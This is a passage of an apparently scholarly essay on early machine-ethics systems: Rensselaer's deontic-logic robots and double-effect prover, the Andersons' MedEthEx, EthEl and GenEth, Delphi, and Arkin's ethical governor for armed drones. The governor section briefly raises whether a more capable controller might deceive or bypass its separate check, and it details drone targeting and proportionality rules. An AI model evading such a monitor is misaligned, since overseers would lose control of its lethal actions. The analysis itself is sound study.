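
Many logicians have concluded that conditional duties need their own operator, meaning "P ought to be the case, given Q". To apply it, you look for the best worlds among those in which Q is true. Given that Jones isn't operating, the best he can do is not tell the patient that he will, and this no longer conflicts with what he should have done in the first place. When Benzmüller and colleagues applied such a logic to the data protection case, it implied the duty to erase the data without producing a contradiction. But they say there is no agreement on the best deontic logic, and they expect none for a long time, so they built a workbench on which people can swap one logic for another and compare the results.

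In 2006 the Rensselaer group was still trying to adapt and program a logic that could handle broken duties. In this method, human overseers select the robot's logic, which is a difficult task. Two overseers who agreed on every rule in the hospital's code could still choose different logics and get robots that behave differently after a colleague's mistake.

### Slow proofs and missing codes

The second threat is speed, because proofs tend to take longer in logics that can express more. Bringsjord and colleagues estimated that a robot's code and background facts would total at most about four million formulas, and thought that computers could already reason over that many quickly enough.

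Besides the number of formulas, the choice of logic creates a difficulty. The group expected to translate its richer logics into first-order logic, which can express "all" and "some". A program searching for a proof in first-order logic will eventually find one if it exists. If none exists, the program may search forever, and while it runs nobody can tell whether there is a proof to find.

Under their rule, a robot without a verdict must consult its overseers and suspend its behaviour until they settle the question. In his talk, Bringsjord explains that people have to help because machines are "such dim reasoners". The rule is sensible for R1, whose patient stays on life support in the meantime. It is much less sensible for R2, whose patient goes without pain relief during the wait, which is one of the two harms the overseers wanted to prevent. So somebody has to decide, for each task, what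 counts as doing nothing.

The third threat is that people may be unable to state a code at all. The group thought that machines could not work directly from ordinary language and would not for the foreseeable future (developers now give language models codes written in English), so stating a code meant writing formulas. Even Asimov's First Law, that a robot may not injure a human being or let one come to harm, needs more than the hospital example does. They suggest something like this:

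For every robot x, human y and state of affairs p, if p is injurious to y, then x ought to see to it that not-p.

Taken literally, the formula obliges every robot to prevent every injury to everybody. Weld and Etzioni had avoided a similar result in 1994 by not requiring their softbot to repair damage that it didn't cause. The formula also uses the word "injurious" without defining it, and a programmer would need that definition most.

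### Automating the doctrine of double effect

The Rensselaer researchers later turned from choosing between whole codes to programming a single moral principle. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, took up the principle of double effect, which Pereira and Saptawijaya had already programmed. In the Rensselaer version, an action complies if it meets these conditions:

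- It is not forbidden in itself.
- Its good effects outweigh its bad ones by more than a set amount.
- The agent intends the good effects and none of the bad ones.
- The bad effects are not a means to the good ones.
- The agent would rather not be in a situation where it has to do this.

They needed a much richer logic than the one for the hospital robots, with operators for what an agent knows, believes, desires and intends. Its "ought" is conditional, which they say blocks the standard contradictions, a problem the earlier paper had left open.

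The condition about means was the hardest one they tried to formalise. They test it by deleting, from the description of the situation, every statement that mentions the people or objects involved in the bad effect. If the good effect would no longer come about, the bad effect was a means to it. For example, suppose you could save five people from a runaway trolley by pushing a man into its path. With him deleted from the description, nothing stops the trolley, so harming him is a means. If you instead divert the trolley onto a side track where a man happens to be standing, the five are still safe when he is deleted, so harming him is a side effect.

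Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call the definition "far from perfect". It becomes hard to interpret when the two events share an object, as when a bat hits a window and the window breaks, because deleting everything involved in the blow also deletes the window. Still, the program simulated scenarios that researchers had used to test whether people follow the doctrine.

They left the last condition, the agent's reluctance, for future work because it requires reasoning about what the agent would prefer if things were different. As in the hospital example, somebody must already have classified actions as forbidden or not and put a number on how good or bad each effect is. Somebody must also choose how much the good must exceed the harm.

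They also propose using the doctrine as a separate layer that checks another AI system. That system could even be a neural network, provided it exposes a few parameters of its model. This condition may be hard for a trained network to meet, because the check depends on what the system intends.

*AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) extends the programme to guns. It describes a hypothetical gun containing an AI that locks it when firing would be wrong. In the first of two simulations, the AI proves in under a second that it must lock a would-be killer's gun. In the second, it takes three seconds to prove that it must not lock the gun of a police officer who will kill the attacker to save four colleagues, an exception based on the doctrine of double effect.

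Before they could run the first proof, they had to say why killing is wrong, which they remark ethicists know is difficult. Their answer is that killing someone removes any chance the person has of reaching their future goals. In the simulations, as they summarise it, this becomes a rule against preventing another human from achieving their goals, unless double effect permits it. That rule is far too broad. You would break it by buying the last ticket to a concert when you knew somebody else was on the way to buy it. The rule works in the simulations because they include no such cases.

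They still had not formalised the agent's reluctance. Their *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola 2021) is about how a machine should settle an ethical question using information from several other machines. In *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord argue that ethical controls will be dangerously brittle unless engineers build them into a robot's operating system. Horty's logic also remains a candidate outside Rensselaer. Shea-Blymyer's *Deontic Logic for Normative Autonomous Systems* (2021) surveys its strengths and weaknesses for machines that have to obey norms. Published examples are still mostly small simulations in which people supply the values.

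### Whether the logicians had already asked

Philosophers and logicians had already raised nearly every difficulty that the Rensselaer researchers reported, and the researchers generally knew it. Yet their work ought to be a favourable case for the precision version of the novelty claim, which holds that programming ethics exposes new questions, since few people have tried to write ethics down more exactly.

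The need to represent agents is one example. Bringsjord and colleagues trace logics of action back to von Wright in 1951, and McNamara (2006), a reference article published the same year as their paper, lists the need for agency among the standard puzzles. Chisholm's puzzle was more than forty years old by then. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* groups the proposed solutions into families, which include changing the operator, changing the conditional, and adding time or action. The puzzle also had practical relevance in computer science, where Meyer, Wieringa and Dignum discuss it in connection with specifying information systems, since some constraints on those systems are ideals that users may violate.

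The same goes for means and side effects. In 1967 Philippa Foot imagined cavers trapped behind a fat man stuck in the only exit, and asked whether they could blow him up and claim that his death was merely a side effect. She thought the claim absurd, but it is hard to say exactly how close a harm must be to what someone intends before it counts as intended too. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's deletion test is a new, admittedly rough answer to that question.

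The best evidence on the other side comes from a different project, in which researchers formalised an argument by the philosopher Alan Gewirth. He argued that anybody who acts for a purpose must, on pain of contradicting themselves, accept that everyone has rights to freedom and well-being. *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019) reports that theorem provers helped reveal hidden issues in his argument. So philosophers can find things they had missed by formalising an argument exactly. Benzmüller and colleagues also describe a prover finding an unnoticed inconsistency in Kurt Gödel's argument for the existence of God. Both discoveries came from checking an argument line by line, which didn't require a robot.

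R2's wait for its overseers is a more promising candidate for a new question, because it arises from the rule that a robot must have a proof before it acts. But a nurse who is unsure whether a dose is right also has to do something in the meantime, and hospitals have procedures for that. The robot's designers have to decide in advance, for every task, what it should do while it waits. This means more decisions, some of which may be difficult, but they probably do not raise a new kind of ethical question.

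A defender of the precision version can reply that philosophers had asked these questions but never had to agree on the answers. Almost seventy years after von Wright, Goranko (2020), in *How deontic logic ought to be*, still calls the formalisation of reasoning about norms "notoriously problematic". This did little harm while deontic logic was used only in academic papers, since a surgeon's colleagues don't work out their duties from axioms. A robot that did would need a solution to Chisholm's puzzle before it started work. If this is all the precision version means, the Rensselaer work supports it, but logicians had already asked the questions, and the robot only made answering them urgent.

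## Learning a moral principle from cases: the Andersons' advisors

The Rensselaer method requires people who can write down an ethical code before the robot starts work. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, wanted a method for people who can't yet do this but can say what is right in particular cases. With their colleague Chris Armen, they wrote a program to work out a principle from those verdicts. They had first tried a moral theory that already came with a procedure.

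### JEREMY and moral arithmetic

The program JEREMY is based on the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham's idea that finding the right act is a matter of "moral arithmetic". The user lists the possible actions and the people each one affects, then estimates how pleasant or unpleasant the result would be for each person, and how likely. Anderson and colleagues scored pleasure from 2 (very pleasurable) through 0 to −2 (very displeasurable), and likelihood as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. For each action, JEREMY multiplies the two numbers for each person and adds up the results. It then recommends the action with the highest total. JEREMY leaves out how long the pleasure lasts, to keep the input form short.

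Suppose a care worker has an hour to fill in the day room, and can play music or read aloud to three residents:

| | Ann | Ben | Cora | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play music | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | −1 × 0.8 = −0.8 | 1.3 |
| Read aloud | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 1.8 |

JEREMY would recommend reading aloud. If the totals had been equal, it would have offered both.

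Anderson and colleagues thought an ideal version of such a program could follow the theory at least as well as people do, since it would calculate instead of guessing, treat people impartially and consider every option. They rejected the theory anyway, because it can permit killing one person to save several others.

JEREMY would recommend smaller injustices too. If the care worker could mildly amuse five residents by humiliating a sixth, the five would contribute 5 × 0.8 = 4 and the victim −2 × 0.8 = −1.6. The total is 2.4, so JEREMY would prefer this to doing nothing, which scores 0.

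The scale is part of the problem. Its lowest score is −2, so agony counts no more than a very unpleasant afternoon, and two mildly amused people are enough to cancel it out. The longer scale a utilitarian would want would only raise the number of amused residents needed, and the Andersons object that no number should be enough.

### One dilemma, three duties

The Andersons preferred W. D. Ross's theory of prima facie duties. Ross relied on judgment to resolve conflicts between duties, so the Andersons looked for a rule in those judgments. They would collect cases on which ethicists agree, have a program find a principle that fits them, then test the principle on further cases and revise it if necessary. They compared this method to Rawls's reflective equilibrium.

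Their program MedEthEx deals with a single dilemma. A health worker has recommended a treatment, and a competent adult patient has refused it. The health worker must decide whether to accept the patient's decision as final or try again to change his mind. She cannot force the treatment on him.

The duties come from a standard textbook, Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. It has four, and the Andersons used three, leaving out justice. They scored each action on each duty:

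- **Nonmaleficence (avoiding harm).** The score runs from −2, if the action will probably lead to severe harm that somebody could have prevented, to +2, if it will probably prevent severe harm.
- **Beneficence (doing good).** The score runs from −2 to +2 in the same way, according to how much the patient's quality of life stands to gain or lose.
- **Respect for autonomy.** Trying again scores −1. Accepting the refusal scores +2 if the refusal is fully autonomous and +1 if it is not.

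To refuse treatment with full autonomy, a patient must understand his condition and what will happen without treatment. He must also be reasonably free of outside pressures, such as a lack of money, and of internal ones, such as pain or an irrational fear.

In one case, a patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because his long-standing religious beliefs forbid medication. The scores are:

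| | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | −2 | −2 | +2 |
| Try again | +2 | +2 | −1 |
| Accept minus try again | −4 | −4 | +3 |

MedEthEx learns only from the bottom row. The experts' verdict is to accept, so the triple (−4, −4, 3) is a positive example, meaning that the first action is better than the second. Subtracting in the opposite order gives (4, 4, −3), a negative example.

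The Andersons trained the program on four cases, which gave it four positive examples and four negative ones. They took the verdicts from a book by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the ethicist on their project.

| Treatment | Why the patient refuses it | Verdict | Right action minus wrong action |
|---|---|---|---|
| antibiotic that would save his life | religious belief | accept | (−4, −4, 3) |
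| drug that would only ease some symptoms of a virus | false rumours that it is unsafe | accept | (0, −2, 2) |
| chemotherapy that would give him a few more months | he has convinced himself that he has no cancer | try again | (2, 2, −2) |
| simple surgery to remove a large growth on his face | depression, which has resigned him to being an outcast | try again | (0, 4, −2) |

### How the program finds a rule

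Inductive logic programming is a form of machine learning that produces logical rules from positive and negative examples. MedEthEx's rule consists of clauses, each of which sets a minimum for the three differences. One action is better than another if it meets all three minimums in at least one clause. The program proceeds roughly as follows:

1. Start with a clause whose minimums are all −4. Every example satisfies it, including the negative ones.
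2. Raise the minimums until no negative example satisfies the clause but at least one positive example still does.
3. If any positive example now satisfies no clause, add another clause and repeat.

In the four negative examples, the autonomy differences are −3, −2, 2 and 2. Raising the minimum for autonomy to 3 therefore excludes them all and keeps the religious patient. The other three patients need clauses of their own, and the finished rule is:

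| Clause | Nonmaleficence at least | Beneficence at least | Autonomy at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | −4 | 3 |
| 2 | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | −4 | −2 |
| 4 | −4 | 3 | −2 |

A minimum of −4 has no effect, because no difference can be lower. Every other minimum is one point above the score of a negative example that the clause had to exclude.

In English, the health worker should challenge a patient's refusal if it is not fully autonomous and if accepting it would either cause any harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit.

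Now take a case that was not in the training set. A patient refuses the same life-saving antibiotic, but because he has heard a false rumour that it is poisonous. Severe harm and a large benefit are at stake, and the refusal is not fully autonomous. For trying again, the differences are (4, 4, −2):

- Clause 1 fails, because −2 is less than 3.
- Clause 2 fails, because −2 is less than −1.
- Clause 3 holds, because 4 is at least 1, 4 is at least −4, and −2 is at least −2.

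Only one clause has to hold for trying again to be better than accepting, and here clause 4 holds as well. For accepting, the differences are (−4, −4, 2), which satisfy no clause, so MedEthEx advises the doctor to try again. The religious patient's case differs by one point of autonomy. Trying again then gives (4, 4, −3), which satisfies no clause, so the doctor should not press him.

### Eighteen cases

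The scales allow 729 different triples, but the dilemma can produce only 18 cases: three levels of harm, three levels of benefit and two kinds of refusal. In the nine cases in which the refusal is fully autonomous, the answer is always to accept it. These are the answers for the other nine, with an asterisk for each training case:

| | No benefit at stake | Some benefit | Large benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
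| No harm at stake | accept | accept* | try again* |
| Some harm | try again | try again* | try again |
| Severe harm | try again | try again | try again |

Four training cases settled the other 14, which the Andersons considered a success. But 12 of those 14 follow from the training cases if we assume that when a reason is strong enough, a stronger reason of the same kind is too. If the doctor should accept a fully autonomous refusal even when the patient will die, she should also accept one when less is at stake, which settles eight cases. If she should try again to change the patient's mind when some harm and some benefit are at stake, she should also try again when more of either is at stake, which settles three. And if she should accept a refusal that loses the patient some benefit, she should accept one that loses him nothing, which settles one.

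Only two cases are left, both in the column with no benefit at stake. An example would be an injection that prevents an infection but does not otherwise improve the patient's life.

The program also had few policies to choose from. If fully autonomous refusals always stand, and higher stakes never weaken the case for trying again, there are 20 ways to fill in the table. The three training cases in the table rule out 17 of them, leaving three. The program selects clauses that restrict as few duties as possible, so it arrived at the policy of trying again whenever there is any harm.

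This choice matters because Anderson and colleagues say that the learned principle supports Ross's view that harming somebody is worse than failing to help. The training verdicts alone do not support this view, because they also fit a rule that treats harm and benefit alike. That rule is to challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous whenever the differences for harm and benefit add up to at least 4. It gives a different answer from MedEthEx in only one case, where some harm and no benefit are at stake. According to the Andersons, ethicists agreed with MedEthEx's answers to all 14 remaining cases. If so, their agreement on that one case supports Ross, and the program contributed by identifying the case.

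The Andersons also argued that no set of fixed weights could replace the clauses, and this follows from their own training cases. If H, B and A are the weights for harm, benefit and autonomy, the religious patient's case requires 3A to be greater than 4H + 4B. The cancer patient's case requires 2H + 2B to be greater than 2A, and so 4H + 4B to be greater than 4A. Together, the two cases require 3A to be greater than 4A, which is impossible if the weights are positive.

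But this impossibility depends partly on the scale the Andersons chose. If they had scored acceptance of a fully autonomous refusal at +10 instead of +2, weights of 1.1 for harm, 0.6 for benefit and 1 for autonomy would have given the right answer in all 18 cases.

### From an advisor to a robot

MedEthEx only gives advice. The Andersons started with an advisor partly because a person could supply the facts, and partly because they expected the public to accept it more easily than a machine that acted on its own conclusions. Their next system, EthEl (short for ethical elder care), does act. It reminds patients to take their medicine and decides when to tell a doctor or other overseer that a patient has refused. The Andersons treated notifying the overseer as equivalent to trying again.

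Anderson and Anderson put the principle into Nao, a small humanoid robot made by the French company Aldebaran Robotics. In 2010 they described it as, to their knowledge, the first robot to use an ethical principle to determine its actions. Nao could find the patient, bring her the medicine, talk to her and email the overseer.

The overseer first tells the robot when the dose is due. The overseer also specifies how much harm missing it could do and how soon, and how much good taking it could do and how soon that benefit would be lost. The robot then recalculates its duties as time passes. For example, if a missed dose would do severe harm after four hours and the harm rises steadily, it will reach "some harm" after two. The robot reminds the patient once its principle favours reminding her over leaving her alone, and notifies the overseer once she could come to harm or lose considerable benefit.

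EthEl determines how many hours a patient may go without her medicine, though the answer comes mostly from what the doctor enters in the form. Unlike McLaren's advisor on engineering ethics, EthEl also governs its own conduct, and it did so years before researchers close to the alignment community began to train systems on human judgments.

The Andersons' principle for a care robot differs from the one in MedEthEx. As they state it in 2010, the robot should challenge a patient's decision whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would seriously neglect her welfare. They no longer require that her refusal be less than fully autonomous. MedEthEx would advise a doctor to respect a competent patient who refuses her pills on religious grounds, but a robot following the 2010 wording would report her refusal. Reporting a refusal is a mild intrusion, and a robot may have no good way to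 find out her reasons, but the missing condition had decided half of the original 18 cases.

The Andersons imagined a more capable EthEl that would use such a principle to decide what to do throughout the day. It would charge its batteries until its duty to help people outweighed its duty to maintain itself, then make its rounds, and drop a minor errand to find a nurse for a resident in distress. In the 2021 conversation that Anderson and colleagues published, Susan Leigh Anderson argues that such a machine never has to work out whether a situation is an ethical one, because there are always better and worse things to do. The learned principle should cover all its actions, "no matter how trivial".

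### GenEth and the missing child

The Andersons had chosen MedEthEx's duties and scales before training began. Anderson and Anderson (2014) present GenEth, a program that starts with no duties and builds up both duties and scales in a dialogue with an ethicist. The ethicist enters a case, chooses the better of two actions, and lists the features that matter and how strongly each is present. From this the program infers duties to increase some features and reduce others.

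The most useful part of the method is how it handles contradictions in the ethicist's verdicts. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, the program detects the conflict. The ethicist can keep both verdicts only by finding a feature that distinguishes the cases or by scoring them on a finer scale.

The main example is a car that can take control from its driver. The ethicist supplies six cases. The car should not intervene if the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object, or is speeding to get a passenger to hospital. It should intervene if he:

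- drifts in and out of his lane with nothing ahead;
- greatly exceeds the speed limit for no apparent reason;
- fails to brake for a person in front of him;
- starts to brake for a bale of hay when the car close behind would run into him.

GenEth produces a five-clause principle from these cases. An action is preferable under one clause if it is better at keeping the car in its lane, and under another if it is better at preventing imminent harm to people. Neither clause has any further condition.

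If a driver swerves out of his lane to avoid a child, then under the principle that GenEth learned, it is preferable for the car to take control and steer him back, because that is better for keeping to the lane, but also preferable to leave him alone, because that is better for preventing harm. Anderson and colleagues had complained in 2006 that Ross's duties could make the same act both right and wrong, and GenEth's principle has the same fault in an ordinary emergency.

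Anderson and Anderson claim only that the principle is consistent with its six training cases, and they expect further cases to refine it. If an ethicist entered the case of the child, the program would have to tighten the clause about lanes, but someone would have to think of that case first.

They tested GenEth with what they call an Ethical Turing Test. Five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions about reminding patients to take medicine, reconsidering a refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Their answers matched GenEth's in 123 of 140 instances, or about 88 per cent. All five agreed with the program on 17 questions, and a majority did on the other 11.

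The result is less impressive than it sounds. About 60 per cent of the questions were training cases, where a match shows only that the ethicists share the verdicts used to train the program. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program every time. Without her, the agreement rate is 95 out of 112, or about 85 per cent.

The ethicists disagreed most about whether to reconsider a refused treatment, which is MedEthEx's original dilemma. The Andersons had chosen medicine in 2006 partly because its ethicists agree more than those in other fields do. In 2014 they suggested that the refused-treatment dilemma is too ethically sensitive for a machine to handle on its own in any case, and they were encouraged by the clearer agreement in the other three areas.

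### Delphi, and learning from everybody

The Andersons used a handful of expert verdicts. Delphi, a language model that Liwei Jiang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021, learned from about 1.7 million examples of ordinary people's moral judgments. Users describe a situation in everyday words, and nobody has to score duties. Delphi can classify helping a friend as good but helping a friend spread fake news as bad.

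In 2025, Jiang and colleagues reported that Delphi handled unfamiliar situations better than off-the-shelf language models, but that its judgments showed pervasive biases and reflected other cultures only to a limited extent. They described it as predicting the moral judgments of participants in the United States, a more modest aim than finding out what is right.

Michael Anderson doubted in 2021 that deep learning had much to offer machine ethics, because it needs a great deal of data and little ethical data exists. Delphi weakens that argument, at least if judgments from the general public are acceptable training data. His other objection, that such systems are black boxes whose behavior nobody can guarantee, is harder to answer. A reader can work out by hand which two cases MedEthEx's training left open, but there is no similar list for Delphi or for chatbots trained on human ratings.

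The comparison also bears on the conditions version of the claim, which holds that trained machines raise new ethical questions. A learning system's bias toward simple rules may alone settle a moral question that its trainers never posed. This happened in MedEthEx, which was trained on four cases. The problem therefore predates large trained models, though it is much harder to detect in them.

### Whether the programs raised new questions

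MedEthEx looks like the best evidence among the early projects for the precision version of the novelty claim, because the program could not run without the procedure that Ross had left out. Its principle, that any harm justifies another attempt to change the patient's mind but a loss of benefit does so only if it is large, is more exact than anything in Ross. In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, published in Philosophy Now, the Andersons suggest that such work might even lead to new ethical theories.

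But the bioethicists Buchanan and Brock, whose verdicts the Andersons used, had already argued that a patient should have to show more competence to make a choice when more is at stake. That is very close to the idea that a doctor may question a doubtful refusal if it would do harm. The program usefully condensed a set of verdicts already in their book into one sentence.

People also supplied the scores. MedEthEx asks a doctor a series of questions and converts her answers into numbers, using rules that the Andersons obtained from ethicists. Somebody must already have decided that believing a false rumour makes a patient's refusal less than fully autonomous and that following a religious ban on medicine does not, and those decisions are enough to settle half of the cases.

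But choosing a score can itself start a philosophical argument. John Hooker and Tae Wan Kim, who later worked on combining ethical principles with machine learning, took up another of the Andersons' cases, in which a patient does not want to take a medicine at the set time, though it would make her slightly more comfortable. The Andersons conclude that the robot should not notify the overseer, because this would violate her autonomy.

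Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, deny that the report would violate the resident's autonomy. They argue that you violate someone's autonomy only by interfering with her plans, and that wishing the overseer would not find out is a preference, not a plan. The report would interfere with her plans if she lost privileges that she meant to use, but even then it would not violate her autonomy if she had given informed consent to the arrangement when she entered the home.

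The precision version predicts this sort of question, since a philosopher can write that patients deserve respect without saying whether telling a third party is disrespectful. The question is not quite new, because nurses also have to decide when to pass on what a patient has said. But the Andersons had to answer it with a number, which gave Hooker and Kim a definite claim to reject.

### Should machines learn from ethicists' intuitions?

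Hooker and Kim object to the whole method as well as to that score. Experiments suggest that morally irrelevant details can sway people's moral intuitions, and Hooker and Kim argue that professional ethicists' intuitions are no more reliable. It seems odd to train autonomous machines on human intuitions if human error is a reason to build them.

Their evidence about ethicists is indirect, as they acknowledge in a footnote, because the research they cite compares ethicists' behaviour with their stated beliefs rather than comparing their intuitions with other people's. The Andersons reply that ethics has experts as other subjects do, and that ordinary people's judgments are often partial and inconsistent. Hooker and Kim quote the Andersons' claim that expertise "comes from thinking long and deeply about ethical matters". The claim is plausible, but the test of GenEth does not establish it,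 because experts can agree with one another and still be wrong.

Another problem is what to do when ethicists disagree. The Andersons would not let a machine decide such cases. Hooker and Kim answer that the machine may have no alternative, since doing nothing is also a choice. When duties are almost evenly balanced, Michael Anderson suggests choosing either option when time runs out. This works for a close call, but not when half the experts think one option is clearly wrong.

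Susan Leigh Anderson used to think that machines should not act on their own where lives are at stake, but by 2021 she accepted that the public should help to choose what driverless cars do when somebody may die. She reasoned that people might then accept the cars, which would cause fewer deaths than human drivers. For these decisions, she would have a majority of the public supply the verdicts instead of ethicists.

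Another of Hooker and Kim's objections fails against the clauses because they do not add up scores. Hooker and Kim imagine a company that gives false evidence to send an innocent manager to prison, which benefits 10,000 people. To forbid this, they say, the Andersons would have to score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001, and there is no reason why her autonomy should be worth more when more people stand to gain. JEREMY does add up scores, so it has this problem. A clause can instead set a minimum for autonomy that no amount of benefit overrides. MedEthEx applies such a minimum when it accepts a patient's fully autonomous refusal of treatment even though the refusal will be fatal.

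Hooker and Kim would replace intuitions with tests of consistency. An action passes one of these tests only if your reasons for it would still apply if everyone with those reasons acted the same way. Stealing a watch because you can get away with it fails, since the shop would lock up its watches if everyone did so. They say people would then have to judge only matters of fact. But their definition of autonomy also needs support. A nurse who reads out a patient's diagnosis in the day room might not interfere with any of his plans. By their definition, she would then not have violated his autonomy, and anyone who finds that hard to believe is relying on an intuition.

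In *Do machines have prima facie duties?*, Lucas and Comstock (2015) raise a different, utilitarian objection, that the Andersons beg the question. The Andersons favour Ross partly because his theory allows for "needed exceptions" to any single rule, but a utilitarian denies that the rule of producing the most good needs exceptions. Lucas and Comstock defend a version of utilitarianism that, roughly, requires a good enough result instead of the best one, and say that it leads to the same verdict as Ross's duties in the case of the elder-care robot.

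Michael Anderson came close to conceding the point in 2021. He allowed that net good might be the only thing that matters ethically, but thought a longer list of features may be needed to show the reasoning behind a decision. This argument supports using the duties to explain decisions, whether or not Ross was right about what makes an act right.

The theories are harder to reconcile in the case of the religious patient. Another conversation about the antibiotic would displease him a little and might save his life, so a utilitarian who counts only pleasure and displeasure would probably tell the doctor to try again. If the Andersons had used utilitarians' verdicts, MedEthEx would have learned a different principle from the same cases.

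## A check on lethal force: Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, chose a subject on which governments had already written many rules, whereas the Andersons had to work out a principle that ethicists had not written down. The laws of war forbid attacks on civilians, hospitals and soldiers who have surrendered. An army's rules of engagement add instructions about when its forces should fire. Arkin wanted armed robots to obey both.

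In his final report to the US Army Research Office, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, Arkin (2009) described the aim as an artificial "conscience" for robots. The best-known part of this conscience is the ethical governor, which Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan presented in 2009. They named it after the device James Watt used to keep steam engines within safe limits. The governor sits between the controller, the software that chooses the robot's actions, and the actuators, which move the robot and fire its weapons. The controller still chooses what to do, but no lethal action can go ahead unless the governor permits it.

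### From a proposed attack to a shot

When the controller proposes to use lethal force, the governor works through five steps:

1. **Turn perception into statements.** Software converts sensor readings, intelligence and the mission map into logical assertions, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" (the area where the mission allows attacks) or "the target is near a medical facility".
2. **Check the identification.** The robot's perception system labels the target, for instance as a combatant, and gives a degree of certainty. This must reach a threshold that people set before the mission.
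3. **Check the prohibitions.** These come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. If even one applies, the governor blocks the attack.
4. **Check for an obligation.** At least one rule of engagement must require the attack.
5. **Check proportionality.** Starting with the most effective weapon, the governor looks for the firing position that would destroy the target with the least other harm and without breaking a prohibition. If the harm is still too great for the target's importance, it tries a less powerful weapon. If no weapon will do, it blocks the attack.

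After blocking an attack, the governor alerts the human operator and reports the rule responsible to the robot's planning software, which can then change the plan. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot notifies friendly forces so that they can take the target prisoner.

The robot stores the laws of war in a long-term memory. Changing them requires two-key permission, so nobody can do it alone. The robot stores the rules of engagement, which differ between missions, in a short-term memory.

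The robot fires only when an explicit order requires it to. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan explain in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* that this makes responsibility easier to trace, because one person wrote the order and another accepted it.

Arkin cites the Rensselaer group's deontic logic, but his prototype does not use it. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner say that ordinary logic is enough because the laws of war and rules of engagement state fairly clearly what they forbid and require. They think deontic logic would be more useful in health care.

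With the governor, missing information can either prevent an attack or allow one. The robot holds its fire if it cannot identify its target or has no order to attack it. But if its map leaves out a hospital, nothing triggers the rule that protects hospitals, and the attack can go ahead.

### A funeral and a convoy

The team tested the governor in a simulator. An unmanned aircraft flew a set route, looking for enemy soldiers and vehicles, and was allowed to attack them only inside two kill zones.

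In one scenario, the aircraft finds enemy fighters at a funeral in a cemetery. The team based this loosely on a 2006 event in which the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. The controller proposes an attack. The fighters are inside a kill zone and the aircraft has identified them with enough certainty, but one rule prohibits attacking targets near a cultural landmark, and the cemetery counts as one. The governor suppresses the attack, and the aircraft continues its mission.

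Even this simple rule required some interpretation. The text attached to it prohibits attacking cultural property, but the programmed version prohibits attacking anybody near cultural property. Somebody had to decide what distance counts as near and that a cemetery counts as cultural property.

In the other scenario, the aircraft finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. The convoy itself is a lawful target, and a rule of engagement says that the aircraft must attack enemy convoys. The governor therefore moves on to proportionality, where it uses this table:

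| Military necessity | No collateral damage | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | allowed | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| 2 | allowed | allowed | forbidden | forbidden |
| 3 | allowed | allowed | allowed | forbidden |
| 4 | allowed | allowed | allowed | forbidden |
| 5 (highest) | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |

The mission has a necessity of 2, so the governor permits only low collateral damage. It rejects positions from which the bomb would damage the hospital, because damaging a hospital is prohibited at every level of necessity. It also rejects those that would damage the apartment building, because the harm would be too great for a target of this importance. It then finds a position that spares both buildings but may kill whoever is in the taxi. The governor treats this as low collateral damage and permits the attack.

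If a commander had rated the mission at 1, the governor would have had to reject that position, try a smaller weapon, and hold fire if that weapon also endangered the taxi. The occupants' survival may therefore depend on one digit entered before anybody knew about the taxi. The team called the table's values hypothetical, and the table has no figure for how many deaths count as low.

Arkin and his colleagues base this part of the governor on the philosopher Michael Walzer's principle of double intention. The principle of double effect can excuse civilian deaths that are only a side effect of an attack, but Walzer adds that soldiers must also try to reduce those deaths as far as possible. The governor falls somewhat short of this because its search stops at the first weapon that gives an acceptable result. It would not try a smaller weapon that might have spared the taxi but been less likely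 to destroy the convoy.

The governor has all four marks of the engineering framing, at least in simulation. But the team wrote both the rules and the scenarios. The scenarios therefore show that the program applies its rules as intended, and show little about how it would handle a situation nobody had planned for.

### An aggressive controller

In both scenarios, the controller proposes to attack every enemy it identifies. Arkin's team set it up this way to demonstrate the governor, and this is the main difference between their system and the other two. The Rensselaer robots and the Andersons' care robot use their ethical principles to choose their actions, so their good conduct depends on the part that chooses. Arkin's aircraft behaves acceptably even though its controller has no restraint.

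The team did not recommend building a real robot like this. According to Just Security's summary of Arkin's 2009 book, the governor is one of four parts of a wider design. Another part would build ethical limits into the robot's controller so that it would seldom propose a forbidden attack. An "ethical adaptor" restricts the robot after something has gone wrong, and a "responsibility advisor" tells operators what they are responsible for.

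The governor can block an attack when the controller's judgment is poor, but it relies on the robot's perception being accurate. It gets most of its facts from the same sensors and software that the controller uses. If they misidentify a wedding party as a group of fighters, the controller will propose an attack and the governor may allow it. The controller also does not try to deceive or bypass the governor, so the demonstration does not show whether a separate check would work on a more capable machine.

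### Telling combatants from civilians

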